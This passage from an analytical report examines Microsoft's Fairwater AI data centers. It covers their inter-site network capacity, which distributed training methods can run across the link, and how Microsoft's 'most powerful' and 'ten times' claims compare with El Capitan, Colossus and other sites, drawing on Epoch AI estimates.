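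Published figures for the AI WAN's capacity range from hundreds of terabits per second (Tb/s) to many petabits per second (Pb/s). A petabit is 1,000 terabits. In May 2025, Guthrie said the network supported "up to 400 terabits", according to a transcript quoted in Lockwood's *Multicluster training*. In November, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the planned capacity at over 300 Tb/s, expandable to more than 10 Pb/s. It is unclear from either source whether its figure applies to the link between Wisconsin and Atlanta or to a larger part of the network. On the Atlanta tour, Guthrie also mentioned a "one petabit network", but he was describing the connection between nearby buildings there.

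All of these capacities are small compared with that of the network inside a building. At 800 Gb/s each, 150,000 GPUs in one building can together send 120 Pb/s, which is 400 times the capacity of a 300 Tb/s long-distance link. If they shared that link equally, each GPU would get 2 Gb/s. Even a 10 Pb/s link would give each GPU only a twelfth of its speed within the building.

Expanding the link should be fairly cheap. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes that one pair of fibers carries 51.2 Tb/s, so a 300 Tb/s link would need six pairs and a 10 Pb/s link about 200. Epoch estimates that burying new cable costs $53,000 per kilometer, or roughly $60 million for the distance between the two sites. That is less than 2 percent of Microsoft's stated cost for the first Wisconsin facility.

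The 120,000 miles of fiber in Microsoft's announcements is a national total, not the length of this link. Microsoft says some of the dedicated fiber is newly laid and some is repurposed from cables it acquired years earlier. Network companies usually count every strand in a cable separately, so a 700-mile cable with 100 strands would count as 70,000 fiber miles.

### What kinds of training can cross the link

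Data parallelism is the easiest way to train one model at two distant sites. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes different training data. In each training step, the sites calculate changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At the end of the step, they exchange these changes and combine them so that the copies stay identical.

For a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters, each site has to send 16 terabits to the other. At 300 Tb/s this takes 53 milliseconds, plus about 6 milliseconds for the signal to arrive. The table gives the total time for different models and link capacities, assuming that the job has the whole link to itself and that the full capacity is available in each direction.

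| Parameters | 300 Tb/s | 1 Pb/s | 10 Pb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 59 ms | 22 ms | 7 ms |
| 10 trillion | 539 ms | 166 ms | 22 ms |
| 100 trillion | 5.3 s | 1.6 s | 166 ms |

These delays matter less when each step takes longer. In Epoch AI's example of a very large future training run, a step lasts about five seconds, and a 59-millisecond exchange would lengthen it by little more than 1 percent. It would lengthen a one-second step by 6 percent. Engineers can hide some of the delay by starting the exchange before the calculations finish.

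Sparse models make this harder because they do less arithmetic for each parameter the sites must exchange. Microsoft's MAI-1, for instance, has a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion for each token, according to Lockwood's *MAI-1*.

Microsoft says it designed the Fairwater network to support models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". At 300 Tb/s, exchanging updates for even 100 trillion parameters would take longer than Epoch AI's five-second training step. A model that size would need the multi-petabit version of the link or a method that exchanges updates less often. In its example of a 72-trillion-parameter model trained at 23 sites along 4,800 kilometers of fiber, Epoch assumes 6 Pb/s between neighboring sites. It calculated that each exchange would take about 220 milliseconds and that the exchanges would lengthen training by at most 5 percent.

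Tensor parallelism, which splits individual calculations among GPUs, is impractical across the link between the sites because the GPUs have to exchange partial results several times in every layer of the model. With 100 layers and four exchanges per layer, the one-way delay alone would add more than two seconds to each pass through the model. In a Microsoft test on 128 racks, tensor-parallel traffic stayed on NVLink, while data-parallel traffic went over the MRC network and overlapped with the calculations.

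Pipeline parallelism places different layers of a model on different GPUs. The GPUs pass data on only where one group of layers ends and the next begins, so this method could work across the link between the two sites if the GPUs had enough other work to do while the data was in transit.

Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic training data are easier to spread across distant sites than ordinary pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. One site could generate the attempts while the other updated the model and occasionally sent back new copies. These kinds of work may be a more common use of the AI WAN than a single synchronized job.

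Developers can also reduce the traffic by letting each site work alone for longer. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 Gb/s. In Google's experiments, models trained this way scored 64.1 percent on benchmarks, against 64.4 percent with conventional training. The test did not show that the method works as well for models a hundred times larger. If it does, much of the AI WAN's capacity will be unnecessary for training.

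### Evidence of a job spanning both sites

Nadella told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that with the AI WAN "you can go to the Wisconsin data center" and run a training job with all the sites "getting aggregated". He was describing what the design allows, but Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft general manager, went further in a company article the same month, describing "a network of sites supporting that one job" in the present tense. The Wisconsin Fairwater did not start up until April 2026, so no job could have used both Fairwaters when they spoke.

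Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have reported a training run across Wisconsin and Atlanta since then. They could have done one without announcing it, because AI companies often keep such details secret.

There is good reason to think it would work. Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites using data parallelism, and OpenAI has confirmed that it used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5, according to *Multicluster training*. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to train across campuses. The closest precedent in distance is a test that Epoch AI describes, in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. The model was much smaller than what Microsoft has in mind, but the network delay between sites would have been nearly the same.

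It is unclear whether anyone has needed both sites yet. Microsoft pre-trained its MAI-Base-2 model in 38 days on 16,000 GB200s, about a tenth of what one Fairwater building holds, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. OpenAI's 75,000-GPU job would also have fit in one building with room to spare. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus as long as they can get enough power there, because long-distance links add complexity and more ways for a job to fail.

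## What "ten times the fastest supercomputer" can mean

Microsoft does not appear to have explained its tenfold claim since making it in September 2025. Its executives did not say which machine they were comparing Fairwater with or what kind of arithmetic they meant, and the result depends heavily on both. The first Wisconsin facility has an estimated capacity about ten times that of El Capitan, then the top-ranked scientific supercomputer, in the low-precision arithmetic used for AI, but only 2.6 times in the high-precision arithmetic used for science. It is about 1.5 to 2 times as large as the largest AI data centers of the time.

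### El Capitan in scientific arithmetic

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, led the June 2025 TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers. The list ranks machines by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test that involves solving a huge system of linear equations. HPL requires FP64, a format with 64 bits for each number, because rounding errors can build up in long scientific calculations. TOP500 (2025) lists El Capitan's measured speed as 1.742 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 calculations per second). Its theoretical peak, the speed it would reach if every chip worked at its full rate, was 2.746 exaflops.

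According to NVIDIA, a GB200 rack has an FP64 peak of 2,880 teraflops (trillions of calculations per second), or 40 per GPU. Epoch AI's estimate for the first Wisconsin facility implies 176,000 GPUs, which would have a combined peak of 7.0 exaflops, 2.6 times El Capitan's. The ratio rises to four if El Capitan's measured speed is used instead, but that compares a theoretical maximum with a test result. Ten times El Capitan's peak would take about 690,000 GPUs and 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, both nearly four times the estimates for the facility.

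GB300s are much slower in FP64. NVIDIA lists 100 teraflops of FP64 for a GB300 rack, about a twenty-ninth of the GB200 figure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) explains that the company gave up FP64 speed for up to 50 percent more speed in a 4-bit format. With GB300s alone, the Wisconsin facility would peak at 0.24 exaflops, less than a tenth of El Capitan's figure. Microsoft is installing both modules across its Fairwater sites, so it probably did not base its claim on FP64.

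### El Capitan in AI arithmetic

AI models can use shorter, much less precise number formats, which chips process much faster. Lockwood's *El Capitan* lists 11,136 nodes at the machine's debut, each with four AMD MI300A chips, for a total of 44,544 chips. AMD rates each chip at 1,961 teraflops in FP8, an 8-bit format, which gives the machine a peak of 87 exaflops. Epoch AI estimates 882 exaflops for the first Wisconsin facility, or 10.1 times as much.

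The ratio is the same in 16-bit arithmetic, which developers also use for training:

| Format | El Capitan peak (exaflops) | Wisconsin peak with GB200s (exaflops) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| FP64, matrix units | 5.5 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| 16-bit | 44 | 440 | 10 |
| FP8 | 87 | 882 | 10 |

The second row is based on the MI300A's circuits for multiplying matrices, which double its FP64 speed. The TOP500's peak figure for El Capitan excludes that doubling.

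This is the best numerical match for Microsoft's claim, but it is an inference, not Microsoft's stated basis. Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4 in either direction, would allow any ratio from about 7 to 14. SemiAnalysis's lower estimate of the number of GPUs gives a ratio of about 9, and 200,000 GPUs would give 11. The table's figures exclude sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some zeros and doubles its advertised speed. NVIDIA includes sparsity in most of its headline figures, and comparing those with AMD's figures without it would give a ratio of 20.

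AMD lists no 4-bit speed for El Capitan's MI300A chips, but comparing Fairwater's 4-bit speed with El Capitan's FP8 speed would also give a ratio of about 20. Microsoft mentioned 4-bit arithmetic in November as a way to "increase total FLOPS", but if it had counted 4-bit speed in September, it could have advertised a number larger than ten.

Choosing El Capitan as the baseline is also a problem. It was the fastest known machine on an FP64 test, but several AI data centers were already much faster in FP8. Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis, had nearly five times El Capitan's FP8 capacity by Epoch AI's estimate. The tenfold ratio therefore depends on picking the fastest supercomputer by FP64 speed and then comparing it with Fairwater using a different kind of arithmetic.

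### Colossus and the other AI sites of 2025

Tom's Hardware guessed in *Microsoft announces 'world's most powerful' AI data center* (2025) that Microsoft was comparing Fairwater with Colossus. The numbers don't support a factor of ten between the two, although the comparison would be natural, since Microsoft calls Fairwater an "AI supercomputer".

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that the site had 209,000 H100e and 268 megawatts of IT power on September 17, 2025, the day before Microsoft's announcement. The estimate was 276,000 H100e in July and again in November, but lower in September because xAI was replacing cooling equipment. The first Wisconsin facility, at 446,000 H100e, has 2.1 times the September figure and 1.6 times the July and November figure.

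A site ten times as large as Colossus would need between 830,000 and 1.1 million Blackwell GPUs. heise online's *Microsoft unveils the "world's most powerful data center"* similarly took Microsoft to mean ten times the best-equipped data center. Since several companies already had sites with more than 100,000 accelerators, it concluded that Fairwater could approach a million GPUs. At 2.09 kilowatts each, a million GPUs would need about 2.1 gigawatts, whereas Microsoft gave a maximum of 400 megawatts for the first phase.

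By then, the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's data was New Carlisle, not Colossus. New Carlisle, an Amazon site that serves the AI company Anthropic, had 300,000 H100e from June 2025. The Wisconsin facility is about 1.5 times that size.

In FP64, the Wisconsin facility would be slower than Colossus, because Nvidia's older chips were better at it. An H100 can reach at least 60 teraflops in FP64 with its matrix units, according to *Colossus versus El Capitan*, compared with 40 for a GPU in a GB200. The 200,000 H100s and similar H200s that Epoch AI counts at Colossus in February 2025 would have a peak of about 12 exaflops, compared with 7 for the Wisconsin facility.

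The completed Wisconsin campus could have more than ten times Colossus's 2025 capacity. Epoch AI projects 4.5 million H100e for it, 16 to 22 times as much as Colossus had. But Guthrie made the claim about a three-building data center that Microsoft expected to open in early 2026. Even with the second facility, the site would have only three to four times the capacity of Colossus.

### The comparison with GPT-5

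Guthrie called the Atlanta building a tenfold increase over what had trained GPT-5. He presented this as part of a trend, saying Microsoft had tried to multiply its training capacity by ten every 18 to 24 months.

The first pair of Atlanta buildings has an estimated 388,000 H100e, so Guthrie's ratio implies that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on about 39,000. That is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, which it says OpenAI uses, had 58,000 H100e in January 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. But Goodyear had grown to 210,000 H100e by September, and the ratio would be less than two if OpenAI had used a cluster that large. Neither company appears to have published the size of the GPT-5 cluster.

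A cluster with ten times the capacity doesn't necessarily produce a model trained with ten times the computation, because total computation also depends on how long the job runs and how efficiently it uses the chips.

### Peak speed and delivered speed

All these ratios use peak arithmetic speed, which no real job reaches. El Capitan achieved 63 percent of its FP64 peak on HPL. It achieved 17.4 petaflops, or 0.6 percent of its peak, on HPCG, another TOP500 test that depends much more on moving data to and from memory.

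Training suits GPUs better than HPCG does, because most of the work in training is multiplying large matrices. The chips still lose time waiting for data from memory and from other GPUs, and failures can interrupt the whole job. Developers also keep some calculations in more precise, slower formats. Two sites with the same peak performance can therefore train the same model at quite different speeds.

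Peak figures may understate Fairwater's advantage over older AI sites. Nvidia projects that GB200 racks would train a 1.8-trillion-parameter model four times as fast as the same number of H100s, although their FP8 peak is only about 2.5 times as high. The tighter connections inside each rack can reduce the time GPUs spend waiting. If Nvidia is right, 176,000 Blackwell GPUs would train such a model about as fast as 700,000 H100s. That is still only about 3.4 times the September 2025 capacity of Colossus. Nvidia's figure is also a projection for 32,768 GPUs, not a measurement at Fairwater's scale.

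Microsoft doesn't appear to have published any measured result for a whole Fairwater data center, either from training or from a standard test. HPL-MxP, a version of HPL that allows lower-precision arithmetic, would be a much more informative test of the tenfold claim than ordinary HPL.

### "Most powerful" among scientific supercomputers

On June 23, 2026, Smith called Wisconsin home to "the world's most powerful supercomputer". The same day, the TOP500 ranked LineShine, at China's National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, first in the world. LineShine replaced El Capitan with 2.198 exaflops on HPL, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). No Fairwater system is in the top ten of the June list (TOP500, 2026), where Microsoft's only entry is Eagle, an older H100 system in seventh place. The top ten did not change in November.

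Fairwater's absence from the TOP500 list doesn't show that it is slower than the systems there, because owners choose whether to submit results. Most large AI clusters are missing, but heise online overstated this by writing that private companies do not register their systems, since Microsoft registered Eagle.

A Wisconsin facility with only GB200s would probably beat LineShine. If it achieved the same 63 percent of peak as El Capitan, it would score about 4.5 exaflops, twice LineShine's result. It would still beat LineShine if half its GPUs were GB200s and half GB300s. With only GB300s it would miss the top ten, because even its theoretical peak would be below the tenth-placed machine's 0.435 exaflops. Nadella and Epoch AI both indicate that Wisconsin uses the older GB200s, so Smith's claim is probably true if he was comparing it with scientific supercomputers.

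### "Most powerful" among AI data centers

Microsoft's superlatives are less well supported when the comparison includes other AI sites. In September 2025, seven months before the Wisconsin site started up, Microsoft wrote that it "has built the most powerful, tightly coupled AI supercomputer in the world".

Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site had the most computing power of any AI data center from mid-October 2025 until December 23, when New Carlisle expanded to 470,000 H100e. Atlanta led by less than a third, which is within the usual margin of error. In November, Dwarkesh Patel made the stronger claim that a single Fairwater building was "more powerful than any other AI datacenter that currently exists". Epoch AI's estimate of 388,000 H100e covers two Atlanta buildings, and an even split would give each about 194,000, well below New Carlisle's 300,000 at the time. Patel's claim fits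 the estimate only if one building held more than three-quarters of the capacity, as it would if the other was for storage.

By the time Smith spoke in June 2026, Wisconsin was well behind several other sites, including Microsoft's own in Atlanta. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates:

| Site | Owner | H100e, late June 2026 | H100e, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX's xAI | 1,112,000 | 1,475,000 |
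| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 509,000 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 686,000 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | about 760,000 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 769,000 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 446,000 | 446,000 |

The Wisconsin figure for November assumes no growth since July because Epoch AI doesn't expect the second facility until 2027. Colossus 2 had about 2.5 times Wisconsin's capacity in June and 3.3 times in November. Both differences are far larger than Epoch AI's usual error for one site.

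The order by electrical capacity is slightly different. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists 946 megawatts of IT power at that site from June. New Carlisle passed it in October with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, and was still first in early November in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. By late November, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first again, with 1,246 megawatts. The Wisconsin site has 369 megawatts.

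### One building or one cluster

Smith may have meant a single building or a single connected machine rather than a whole site. Epoch AI doesn't require a data center's buildings to share a network, so its ranking can't show whether his claim is true in either sense.

Wisconsin probably doesn't have the most powerful building. At Colossus 2, only two buildings were ready in June, while workers were still putting the roof on a third. Together the two had 1,112,000 H100e, so at least one must have had 556,000 or more, about 25 percent above the estimate for Wisconsin. A gap of that size could be an error, but Epoch AI's Colossus 2 estimate is more reliable than most because it is based partly on chip counts in a SpaceX stock-market filing.

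The claim is more plausible for a single cluster. According to the filing, the first two clusters at Colossus 2 have about 110,000 GPUs each. A cluster of all 176,000 GPUs in Wisconsin would be 1.6 times as large as either of them, and even one at the 131,072-GPU limit of a simple two-tier network would be larger. SpaceX then added at least 220,000 more GPUs. It is unclear whether these form a single cluster, but if they do, it is probably larger than Wisconsin's.

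Atlanta also complicates this reading because Microsoft described its Fairwaters as identical. Storage may account for the apparent difference between one Wisconsin facility and one pair of Atlanta buildings. If so, Wisconsin could at most share the title with Atlanta.

If both Fairwater sites were counted as one machine, Microsoft would have ranked first in June, with 1,215,000 H100e against 1,112,000 for Colossus 2. Colossus 2 had passed that total by late November. But Smith was speaking only of Wisconsin, and the link between the sites is far too slow for them to work like a single building.
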